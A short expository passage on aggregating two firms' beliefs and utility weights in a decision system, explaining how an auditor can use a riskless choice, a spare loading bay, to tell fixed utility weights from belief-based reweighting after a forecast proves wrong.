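The switch to D doesn't prove that the utility weights have changed. A system that pooled the original beliefs linearly and then updated the result would also give more weight to A's forecasts after a year of growth. It would forecast 0.77 for the second year and also choose D, but it would still count B's gains and losses in full.

An auditor can tell the two systems apart by giving them a choice that involves no uncertainty, such as which firm gets a spare loading bay worth 1 point to A and 2 to B. Both systems would give it to B in the first year. In the second year, the system with fixed utility weights would still give it to B, but the one using each firm's own beliefs would give it to A, because 4.5 × 1 is more than 2. If a change like this follows news about demand, B is losing influence over what the system values because its forecast was wrong.
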